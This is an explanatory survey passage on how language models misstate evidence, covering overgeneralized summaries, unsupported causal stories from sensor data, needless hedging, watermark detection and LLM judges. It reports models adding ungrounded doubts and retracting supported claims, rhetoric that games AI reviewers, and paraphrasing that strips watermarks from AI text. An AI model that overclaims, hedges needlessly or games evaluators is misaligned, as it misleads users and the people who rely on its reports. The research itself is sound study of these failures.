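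Pointing out specific conflicts improved accuracy more than general advice did. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly using search results, 86.8% when told to pay attention to the evidence, and 89.0% when shown the conflicts that ConflictScore had found. The feedback sometimes misled a model. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents said chewing was illegal too. A tool that weighed the documents by reliability might have prevented this error.

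### Overstating a single study

Models also overstate their evidence when they have only one source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. The researchers looked for three changes:

- a result about the people in a study becomes a statement about people in general;
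- a result in the past tense moves into the present;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarized this as showing that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omits the doses and the 26-week period, and it adds a general claim about safety.

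Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew the broader kind of conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts drew it far more often, and telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made it more common.

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
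| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

For full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts wrote for a medical newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured something different from SmoothScore. They checked only whether a summary went beyond the original, not whether the broader claim was justified. A change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as an overgeneralization even if the evidence supports both. Their figures therefore show how often models changed the scope of a finding, including some harmless changes.

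The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a similar fault. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. Most of the models raised it one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. In tests of larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news.

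Small changes can add up when a model works from its own earlier text. After Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences once, 20% of them were more certain than the originals. After five rounds, 40% were. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A research agent that writes its report from notes instead of the original pages can drop a "may" from the source when it takes the notes or when it writes the report.

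The two studies differ on whether it helps to lower a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend it because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at zero, mostly toward greater certainty. They used other models and measured certainty instead of scope, so both results could be right, but users can't rely on a lower temperature to fix the problem.

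People also find certainty hard to judge. The 129 annotators in Belem's study agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 Mini matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did. One or two annotators are therefore an unreliable standard for checking how well an LLM judges certainty, which is another reason to treat SmoothScore's 73-claim test with caution.

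Belem's group also asked the models directly to preserve the certainty of the original. Combined with instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported, this removed most of the bias toward greater certainty. The models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the scientific findings, but they weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them.

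## Explanations of sensor data that claim causes the data do not show

A research paper usually states conclusions and caveats that a model can repeat, but raw data contain neither, so a model explaining them has to infer what they show. Developers of health and fitness apps have begun to use language models to tell people why they slept badly or moved less than usual.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, had three models explain unusual days in the lives of college students. The models often blamed stress or fatigue, though nothing in the data established either. The researchers call this "epistemic overreach", meaning that an explanation implies more than the evidence can justify. It is an inferential gap in which phone and activity records take the place of cited studies. (This is a different team from the one that planted false documents for research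 agents to find.)

### The students' records

The data came from three earlier studies, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. A day counted as unusual if a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one day in six falls that far below average, so many of these days may have had no particular cause.

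The models saw the unusual day, the two days before it and the student's usual levels. They received one of three amounts of evidence:

- **basic:** activity, sleep and self-reported mood, where available;
- **middle:** the basic data plus signals such as phone use, calls or conversation;
- **full:** the middle level plus context, which meant each student's own classes and deadlines in StudentLife, and location and the academic calendar in the other two.

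Both prompts asked what may have contributed to the day. The open prompt added mild reminders, such as to flag weak evidence. The bounded prompt set strict rules: use only the listed data, propose no cause that can't be traced to them, treat missing readings as missing, and hedge when the evidence is thin. Because even the open prompt asked for some caution, the study doesn't show how models answer a request that doesn't ask for any.

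The researchers collected 14,922 explanations, one for each combination of 829 days, three levels of evidence, two prompts and three models. The models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, are all small, so the results don't show how the strongest systems perform.

### One explanation, scored item by item

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each explanation with the data given to the model and answered 16 yes-or-no questions in five groups. The overreach score is the number of yes answers divided by 16.

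One StudentLife participant hardly moved on Sunday, April 21, 2013, and slept 13.86 hours, more than usual. Llama, given the middle level of evidence and the bounded prompt, reported both facts and wrote that it couldn't determine the reason conclusively, but then offered possible reasons.

| Dimension | Does the explanation… | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | name a cause the evidence doesn't support? | Yes |
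| | treat things that occurred together as cause and effect? | No |
| | add a mechanism that can't be seen in the data? | No |
| Missing context | fail to mention relevant missing data? | No |
| | treat missing data as a sign that nothing happened? | No |
| | assume circumstances that the data don't include? | Yes |
| Confidence | present speculation as likely or established? | Yes |
| | fail to hedge when evidence is weak? | No |
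| | draw a broad conclusion about the person from a few days? | Yes |
| Temporal inference | put events in the wrong order? | No |
| | attach evidence to the wrong day? | No |
| | blame a later event for an earlier one? | No |
| | describe a cause and effect that don't fit the timeline? | No |
| Diagnostic inference | infer a health problem or other condition? | Yes |
| | infer a state of mind? | No |
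| | make the day sound more serious than the evidence warrants? | No |

A phone app that tracked a student's activity and sleep recorded nearly 14 hours of sleep and very little movement. The student may have been ill, had a lazy Sunday, or left the phone on a desk, and the readings don't show which.

The questions overlap, so a single sentence that names an illness as the cause could receive several of these marks. The score therefore counts kinds of fault, not separate unsupported claims. A passing guess about tiredness also counts as much as a suggestion of depression.

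### Mostly unsupported causes

Under the open prompt, explanations averaged a score of 0.168 for StudentLife, 0.139 for GLOBEM and 0.142 for CollegeExperience, or between two and three marks each. The table shows the average share of questions in each group that the judge answered yes to.

| Dimension | Range across the three datasets, open prompt |
|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.295–0.394 |
| Confidence | 0.232–0.263 |
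| Diagnostic inference | 0.167–0.220 |
| Missing context | 0.017–0.035 |
| Temporal inference | Almost 0 |

The models usually described the day correctly and kept events in order, then added a cause. These averages give only a minimum for the share of explanations with an unsupported cause. No explanation can score above 1 for causal attribution, so StudentLife's average of 0.394 means that at least 39% of its explanations had some causal fault. The true share could be much higher, because an explanation with one mark out of three scores only a third.

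The four questions about time almost never got a yes, which lowers the overall scores. Without them, StudentLife's average would be 0.224.

GPT-5-nano had the highest open-prompt scores, at 0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for Qwen and 0.05 to 0.12 for Llama. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-nano and Qwen wrote fuller stories, which gave them more chances to go beyond the data. A model can also get a perfect score if it only lists the readings without explaining them.

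To check the rubric, two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all, and 86.3% of the time on individual questions. But Claude, the judge, answered yes to only about 12% of the questions, so a rater who always answered no would have matched it on about 88%. The 0.82 correlation between the two raters' total scores is therefore better evidence than the 86.3% that people can apply the rubric consistently. The researchers don't report how well either rater agreed with Claude, which produced all the main results.

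### What the stricter prompt changed

The bounded prompt lowered the average score by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. As with document-based reports, instructions helped some models much more than others. GPT-5-nano's score fell by about 60%, to roughly 0.08, while Qwen's fell by 6% to 18%. The prompt reduced causal and diagnostic claims more consistently than it reduced overconfident wording.

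One of its rules allows a model to attribute one thing to another as long as the data include both, but the presence of both doesn't show that one caused the other. A model that attributed low activity to a late night could follow this rule and still be treating an association as a cause. A better rule would require evidence in the data against the other explanations.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that hedging doesn't justify naming a cause without evidence, so "may suggest stress" still overreaches if nothing points to stress. This seems too strict when the question was what *may* have contributed. Judge Posner thought the cardiologist's theory about the nicotine patch was worth considering as a conjecture. But mentioning only stress still singles out one possibility without a reason. A better answer would list several possible causes and say what information would tell them apart.

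### Why more data did not reliably help

Each cell in the table gives the open-prompt score with basic, middle and full evidence.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.123, 0.117, 0.123 | 0.123, 0.023, 0.016 | 0.131, 0.123, 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.175, 0.175, 0.159 | 0.177, 0.143, 0.144 | 0.169, 0.151, 0.090 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.211, 0.208, 0.223 | 0.193, 0.213, 0.215 | 0.194, 0.207, 0.200 |

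With more evidence, Llama had much lower (better) scores in two of the three datasets, but GPT-5-nano didn't improve in any. Under the bounded prompt, GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly with each addition of evidence in all three datasets. The researchers think extra data can give a model more facts to report but also more material for a plausible story. StudentLife, the only dataset with students' own deadlines, had the highest average score.

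A deadline can cause a quiet day, but a model's conclusion that it did follows only if the day would have been busier without the deadline. More observations of the same kind don't establish that. Suppose a student's activity was low on 40 of 100 days with a deadline and on 20 of 100 days without one. The difference may have arisen because deadlines kept the student at a desk.

But suppose deadlines have no effect, and it rained on 60 of the deadline days and 20 of the others. If activity is low on 60% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, there will be 36 + 4 = 40 quiet days with a deadline and 12 + 8 = 20 without. The record looks the same. Ten times as many days would make the two percentages more precise, but wouldn't help decide between the explanations. A record of the weather would help, because an analyst could then compare deadline days with other days that had the same weather.

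The extra evidence in the study was new kinds of readings, so it could in principle have included something like the weather record. More often it would have suggested another possible cause without providing a way to test it, because three days in one student's life offer very few comparisons, however many sensors record them.

### Stronger models

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including much stronger ones, on a similar problem. Each model received a story and a table of invented data, which it could analyze by writing code. The researchers had built the causal links themselves, so they knew which effects a model could work out from the story and the data. For the rest, the correct response was to abstain.

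In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields. Soil drainage, which nobody has measured, affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose. An analyst might use the subsidy to estimate how much erosion irrigation causes on average. This requires an extra assumption, such as irrigation having the same effect on every field, but the story gives no reason to believe this. Claiming an answer in cases like this was the models' most common reasoning error, even though they could all identify the causal links in the stories almost perfectly.

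The table gives error rates for five of the models on the two exams. Each rate is a share of the tasks where the model should have abstained or did.

| Model | Answered instead of abstaining, realistic exam | Answered instead of abstaining, hard exam | Abstained wrongly, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.8% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.6% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
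| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.9% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 47.5% | 4.0% |

GPT-6 Astra almost solved this part of the test, so the fault isn't inevitable. The realistic exam had only 16 tasks that required abstention, each attempted three times, so its percentages are rough. Fable's 47.9% may be too high, because safety filters blocked some of its answers and the scoring counts an invalid answer as a failure to abstain. The rates can't be compared with the overreach scores, because these models answered in a fixed format that included a way to abstain, while the explanations of the students' data were free-form.

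Models do worse at noticing plainer gaps in their data. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes answerable spreadsheet questions and either removes data needed for the answer or makes the data contradictory. A model earns full credit for refusing or asking for clarification with a valid reason, and half credit for noticing the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eight models tested, with only 24% of the possible credit. The eight models averaged 16% when data were missing and under 1% when data conflicted. A model that overlooks two conflicting columns may also overlook a reading that contradicts its explanation, although the gaps in this test don't involve causes.

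Whether a model questions a causal claim may also depend on the wording of the question. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on business cases such as a consulting firm whose staff wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI. The models named specific reasons for doubt in 92% to 100% of their answers when asked whether the data showed a causal effect, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for management advice.

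That drop is hard to interpret because five of the six requests for advice left out the data, and some asked only how to present a proposal persuasively. Only the consulting firm case repeated the figure, and its request was open-ended ("How should we judge this?"). There, three of the models raised specific doubts all ten times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so four times. Across all six cases, a one-sentence request to reconsider the advice in terms of cause and effect raised the share of cautious answers to between 73% and 100%. The models could evidently recognize the causal problem but often didn't mention it until someone asked.

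## When AI writers add doubts the evidence does not support

Telling a model to be cautious can make it understate findings instead of overstating them. For example, if the four-day-week report said that the software firms "may have seen some increase in output", it would understate a result that the firms plainly reported. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that recent OpenAI models often added doubts when asked to make a text stand up to criticism. The newest model sometimes withdrew the text's claims altogether.

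An ungrounded qualification is a doubt or limit that a writer adds to a claim without support in the sources. If the factory study covers a single plant, a report that mentions this is adding a grounded limit. But it would be ungrounded to add that the software firms' managers may have been unusually skilled if nothing in the sources suggests they were.

### Counting doubts and tracking claims

The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Twelve models rewrote each paragraph: eight GPT versions, two Claude models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. The researchers gave each model only the paragraph and a note saying where in the paper it came from. The standard request was to revise the paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review".

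An LLM then compared each sentence of the rewrite with the original paragraph, without knowing who had written it. Three kinds of sentence counted as ungrounded qualifications:

- a statement that the results don't show something, or that readers should interpret them in a certain way;
- a limitation, rival explanation or missing check that the original doesn't mention;
- a vague limit such as "in the evaluated settings", which names no settings.

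The main measure is a rate:

ungrounded qualifications per 100 words = 100 × number of such sentences ÷ total words

A 200-word paragraph with three such sentences would score 1.5. The researchers scored the authors' original paragraphs in the same way for comparison.

The rate doesn't show what happened to the authors' own claims, so the LLM also listed all 482 claims in the originals and recorded whether the rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, narrowed, retracted or dropped each one. A claim is "softened" if the rewrite makes it more tentative or limits it to the tested settings, and "retracted" if the rewrite says it is false, has not been shown, or holds only in a narrower form.

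The sentence count is fairly reliable. When the researchers planted sentences of known types, the LLM correctly flagged 97% of the 308 ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the 133 other sentences. Retractions are harder to identify. On a sample of 762 judgments about which claims were retracted, the first model's agreement with two other models was only 0.35 and 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

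### The rise across GPT versions

The table gives results for the standard request.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
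| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6-astra added an ungrounded qualification about once every 106 words, while the authors wrote one about every 2,500 words. It retracted 38 of the 482 claims, and it retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analyzed results. Among the other developers' models, only Grok added many doubts, mainly in discussion paragraphs.

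Newer training may not explain the whole rise. The researchers ran GPT-5.1 and later versions at a high reasoning setting, so the comparison with GPT-4o reflects a change of setting as well as a change of model.

A second task was closer to a research agent's work. For 16 of the papers, the models wrote the paragraphs from scratch, using a sheet of evidence that listed the method, the setup and every result, including unfavorable ones, but left out the authors' interpretations. GPT-6-astra's discussion paragraphs contained 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, and each paragraph had at least one. No other model exceeded 0.22 per 100 words. The authors' own discussions contained 0.38, because the authors knew of limitations that the sheet didn't mention.

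### How the request changes the result

Liao and colleagues also varied the request. The table shows how GPT-6-astra treated the authors' claims under six of the nine versions.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
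| Make the paragraph scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

When asked only to polish, none of the twelve models added noticeably more doubts than the authors had. This is compatible with the finding by Belem and colleagues that models often make a claim more certain when they paraphrase it, because a model can drop a "may" without adding any doubts, and Belem's group tested mostly smaller models.

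A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention reviewers' concerns brought back most of the doubts. GPT-6-astra added 0.61 doubts per 100 words, compared with 0.77 when the researchers reran the peer review request at the same time. Asking it to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants reduced the rate to 0.39. That wording didn't lower the rate for GPT-5.5, which added 0.24, slightly more than its 0.20 with the peer review request. Naming a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most doubts.

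Models added more doubts when they reviewed their own work. The researchers had four models list a paragraph's weaknesses and then revise it to address them. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18%, and Claude Opus 5.5 1.2%. One GPT revision replaced the claim that a network "has better stability properties" with a statement that the authors did not claim this. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Some added caution was inevitable, because the models had to answer the criticism without running new experiments.

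### When the doubts were right

A model given only one paragraph lacks the evidence in the rest of the paper. Two PhD students independently checked whether GPT-6-astra's caution was justified by comparing a sample of its rewrites with the full papers. The sample came from rewrites in which the model had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns.

Two students examined 58 claims, 46 of which the LLM had marked as retracted. They agreed that 18 were retractions, and judged 13 of those justified and one unnecessary. Eight of the 18 were claims that the paper contradicted or supported only in a weaker form, and another eight were explanations that its results neither confirmed nor refuted. None were claims that both students considered fully supported. Counting only these 18 lowers the retraction rate for this request from 9.5% to about 4%, so the 7.9% rate under the standard request may also be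 too high.

In one justified retraction, GPT-6-astra was responding to researchers' claim that their method for explaining a model's output worked better on certain datasets because those datasets were simpler. It replied that the comparison hadn't separated the length of the texts from their other characteristics. It found this missing premise without seeing the rest of the paper, and a reader can do the same with the four-day-week report.

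GPT-6-astra also made unnecessary changes. One paper measured how much different journals simplified their research for lay readers, and its readability scores supported its conclusion about the journal eLife. The model replaced that conclusion with the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Both students found that change unnecessary.

The added qualifications did worse than the retractions. The students judged 60 qualifications, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students considered 36 of the 60 redundant, meaning true but of no use to a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. They agreed that 16 were justified and three were wrong.

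Under the study's rules, any statement that the results don't establish something counts as an ungrounded qualification, even if the objection is sound. That would include the sentence most needed in the four-day-week report, which says that a gain in manufacturing remains unproven. A high rate of ungrounded qualifications is therefore a reason to read the doubts, but not enough reason to delete them.

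### AI reviewers and human readers

Two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reviewed two versions of about 70 paragraphs from each of four writers. The writer had only polished one version, but had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns in the other. The version that addressed concerns scored higher for all four writers. For GPT-6-astra, the average gain was 1.22 points out of 10 overall and 1.84 for soundness.

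The two versions differed in more than their doubts, so the researchers also had Grok 4.7 remove only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of the more cautious rewrites. Overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 and soundness scores by 1.12. Part of the drop could come from losing text, since scores fell most where Grok had cut the most words. Part of it is also justified, because the reviewers had to judge whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, and a narrower claim often matches better. But if most of the removed qualifications were as redundant as those the students checked, the reviewers were also giving higher scores for qualifications that added nothing.

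Human readers reacted differently. Four PhD students each read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra, half in the polished version and half in the cautious one.

| Rating | Polished | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The AI reviewers had rated the cautious versions clearer. All four readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so there is no sign that the doubts misled them, but the questions may have been too easy to reveal a misunderstanding. Four readers are too few to represent readers in general, and none of them saw a version with only the doubts removed.

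AI reviewers sometimes prefer confident text to hedged text. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in both a confident and a hesitant style. All six AI reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the hesitant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version for 40% of the papers and the hesitant version for 6%. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote 120 papers from the same conference and had five models review them. More cautious claims lowered the overall score by an average of 0.35 points, and a narrower scope by 0.29.

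Claude Sonnet 5 was a reviewer in both Liao's study and Li's, so the choice of reviewer can't fully explain why their results conflict. In Li's study, it marked papers down for more cautious claims if it had first rated them between 4 and 7.

The type of caution may matter more. The hesitant papers in Macharla Vasu's study contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, and that much hedging can make sound results seem weak. GPT-6-astra's doubts more often answered a specific objection. It may also matter that Liao's reviewers saw only a paragraph, so they couldn't find support elsewhere in the paper. Nobody has tested these explanations. An LLM judge that compares a report's conclusion with a few quotations also sees only part of the sources, so it may share the reviewers' preference.

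### Telling a model not to hedge

Forbidding doubts can cause other problems. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words. Another LLM then counted the needless doubts in the reports and the facts that the drafts didn't support.

| Method | Needless doubts | Unsupported facts |
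|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59 | 2 |
| Told to avoid defensive writing | 7 | 51 |
| Three separate agents | 2 | 0 |

The ban removed most of the doubts, but the model added about two unsupported facts per report. One draft described a project to cut processing time from 14 days to five. Given a plain request, the model added that delivering the technology alone wouldn't prove the project had met its objectives. Under the ban, it wrote instead that employee readiness was an essential part of the transition, which sounds positive but wasn't in the draft either.

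In the third method, one agent lists questions about the draft, a second keeps those that a reader would probably ask, and a third writes the report without seeing the rejected questions. Chang's results are promising, but they rest on 25 drafts and one LLM's judgments, which no human checked. The third agent also doesn't have to consider doubts beyond the draft and the questions it receives, so it could miss a real objection that the first two overlooked.

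### Why a rubric has to penalize both errors

If a rubric penalizes only overclaiming, a writer can satisfy it by hedging everything, as with SmoothScore. Suppose the evidence supports seven of a report's ten conclusions and the other three go too far. One writer weakens only those three, and another adds "the evidence does not establish this" to all ten. Both satisfy the rubric, but the second has cast doubt on seven conclusions that the evidence supports.

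| Version of the report | Score if only overclaiming loses points | Score if needless doubt also loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Three conclusions weakened | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| All ten conclusions doubted | 10/10 | 3/10 |

A rubric that penalizes only overclaiming can't distinguish a careful writer from one who doubts everything, even though the second writer's report would be almost useless. This could affect real rankings. When Singha Roy and colleagues tested systems with SmoothScore, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 overclaimed about half as often as Claude Opus 5.5. In Liao's study, GPT-5.6-sol, apparently the same model, added about six times as many ungrounded qualifications as Opus 5.5. Some of Sol's lead on SmoothScore may therefore come from a general habit of hedging, though the studies used different tasks and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

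The court tests are also one-sided, but this does less harm in court because the party paying the expert needs a firm conclusion. An expert who testified only that solvents *might* cause multiple sclerosis would be hard to exclude for overclaiming, but wouldn't help plaintiffs who have to prove that solvents can cause it. An AI agent has no client who needs a firm conclusion, and if its developers train it on scores from a one-sided rubric, they may teach it to hedge.

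Some developers already guard against this in training. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, a caption loses reward if it contains too many uncertain phrases:

adjusted reward = reward × exp(−c × hedges above the allowance)

The allowance is one to three hedges for a caption of typical length. If *c* were 0.2, a caption with five hedges too many would keep about 37% of its reward. The penalty discourages a model from hedging everything, but it applies equally to hedges the evidence supports and hedges it doesn't. A report on weak evidence may need many more hedges than a caption.

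An evaluator can ask what supports each doubt, as with any other claim. A doubt has support if a source raises it, or if the evaluator can name a premise that the conclusion needs but the sources don't supply. The caveat "The software firms volunteered" has support because volunteers may differ from other firms, but "Results may vary in other settings" has none unless the author says which settings and why.

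## Two scorecards and what their scores missed

A rubric with sensible criteria can still pass work that fails at its purpose. Two studies from July 2026 each built a detailed rubric for reliability and found that its scores could be misleading. One rubric adds up points for methods of marking AI text, and the other has an LLM judge rate how well peer reviewers reason.

### Watermarks as courtroom evidence

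A watermark in AI text is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which lets someone test later whether a particular model wrote a passage. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked whether such a test would be good enough for a court.

They tested three methods. KGW and Unigram divide a model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and make the model more likely to choose green ones. A detector then checks whether a text has more green tokens than expected by chance. KGW redivides the vocabulary after every token, while Unigram keeps the same division throughout. The third method is Google's SynthID-Text, which they tested using an open-source version instead of Google's own system.

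Their "forensic readiness score" awards up to five points for each of 12 criteria.

| Category | Criteria | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Repeatability, robustness, detectability, quantifiability | 20 |
| Legal | Reliability, peer review, known error rate, testability | 20 |
| Operational | Accessibility, efficiency, documentation, independence | 20 |

A method needs 40 of the 60 points to count as "conditionally forensic ready". It must also pass three gates, and failing any of them overrides the points:

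- the detector has documented error rates that others can compute for themselves;
- attacking the watermark raises the detection score less than 20% of the time;
- repeated tests agree within a stated tolerance.

The researchers generated 30 watermarked texts with each method, ran the detectors, and then had a language model paraphrase the texts.

| Method | Score | Gates | Watermarked texts missed | False alarms on unmarked text | Paraphrases that removed a detected watermark |
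|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 37 | All passed | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 40 | All passed | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 35 | All passed | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 of 184 (5.4%) | 58 of 59 |

Unigram missed the most watermarked texts and was the only method to reach the pass mark.

### How the points hid the failure

The study gives only Unigram's total, but the maximum for each criterion shows how this can happen. Three criteria (detectability, reliability and known error rate) correspond to the error-rate factor in *Daubert*. Together they are worth 15 of the 60 points, so a method could score zero on all three and still reach 45. It could also score zero for robustness, which paraphrasing tests, and finish with exactly 40. A detector that hardly ever works could therefore pass on its speed, documentation, availability and peer review.

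The gate on error rates doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that the rates be known. A detector that missed every watermarked text would pass if its developers reported a miss rate of 100%. A gate that set a maximum miss rate of 50% would have failed all three methods.

Tamim and Khan attribute Unigram's pass to a general limit of scoring by points, and recommend testing methods against attacks alongside the scorecard. That is good advice, but this scorecard's weights and gates also contributed to the pass. The pass depends on a single point, and the researchers haven't tested whether a second rater would award the same scores.

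They also rated the methods on the five *Daubert* factors. All three passed on testability and peer review, failed on error rate and controlling standards, and partly satisfied general acceptance. This scorecard exposes the error rates, but it gives SynthID-Text, the only method with false alarms, the same marks as the other two. Judges also don't tally the factors like this. The National Academies call the test flexible, so a judge could exclude a detector for its error rate even if it did well on the other four factors.

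Tamim and Khan call Unigram "forensically useless", which goes too far. It raised no false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval puts the true rate at 1.6% or less. Even at 1.6%, a watermarked text would be about ten times as likely as an unmarked one to set off the detector (16.7% ÷ 1.6%). A positive result is therefore fairly good evidence of a watermark, but a negative result is almost no evidence that a text is unmarked. So the detector might help a prosecutor who wants to show that an AI wrote a text, but not a student who wants to show the opposite. None of the 12 criteria covers fit, the requirement that evidence be judged by the question it has to answer.

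The test texts had only 50 tokens, and the miss rates might also be lower for longer texts. The KGW and Unigram detectors flag a text when its green count is at least four standard deviations above chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80%), but a 200-token text needs only 129 (about 65%).

### Judging reasoning by how it reads

The second rubric, from *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), rates peer reviews of research papers. It is based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slow, deliberate reasoning. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each review from 0 to 3 on nine dimensions.

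| Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Reliance on impressions (lower is better) | Labels such as "novel" with no support |
| Use of shortcuts (lower is better) | Arguments from authority, familiarity or whether a paper suits the venue |
| Reasoning chain | Premises that lead to a conclusion |
| Specific evidence | Numbers, equations and quotations |
| Falsifiability | Criticisms that someone could refute |
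| Handling of uncertainty | Conditions, and openness to a reply |
| Priorities | Central problems kept apart from minor ones |
| Density of reasoning | Support for each claim |
| Core criticality | Weaknesses that would change the decision |

The judge also gave each review an overall reasoning score from 1 to 5. Human reviews from three 2025 conferences averaged 2.86. The 101 reviews by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews research papers, averaged 3.50.

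To test whether the rubric detects more than style, the researchers used matched pairs of texts that differ mainly in the feature under test. For each of 35 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked one checkable concern, then wrote two reviews of about 250 words. One review made that concern its main criticism, and the other asked for minor additions in equally specific language. The review with the real criticism scored higher in 33 of the 35 pairs, and neither length nor specific wording can easily explain the difference.

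Using the rubric, the judge also correctly classed two human reviews as intuitive, even though each listed 40 numbered weaknesses and 40 matching questions. The items were specific but mostly minor, such as a request for standard deviations.

Chen and colleagues still think that much of the score reflects analytical style. The judge isn't given the paper under review, so it can assess whether a criticism *sounds* central but not whether it is correct. A review with an invented serious flaw might score just as well, and the 35 pairs don't test for that. No one confirmed that the concerns were real faults, and models from the same family both wrote and rated the reviews.

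Two other results support the researchers' doubts. Adjusting for length and venue cuts the AI reviewer's lead over humans by 74%, from 0.65 points to 0.17. Scores on the nine dimensions also tend to rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation among the human reviews. The judge seems to base all nine scores on one impression of how analytical a review sounds. One dimension also rewards hedging, which some models add whether or not the evidence calls for it.

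The researchers propose three remedies:

- The judge should cite the passage behind each verdict.
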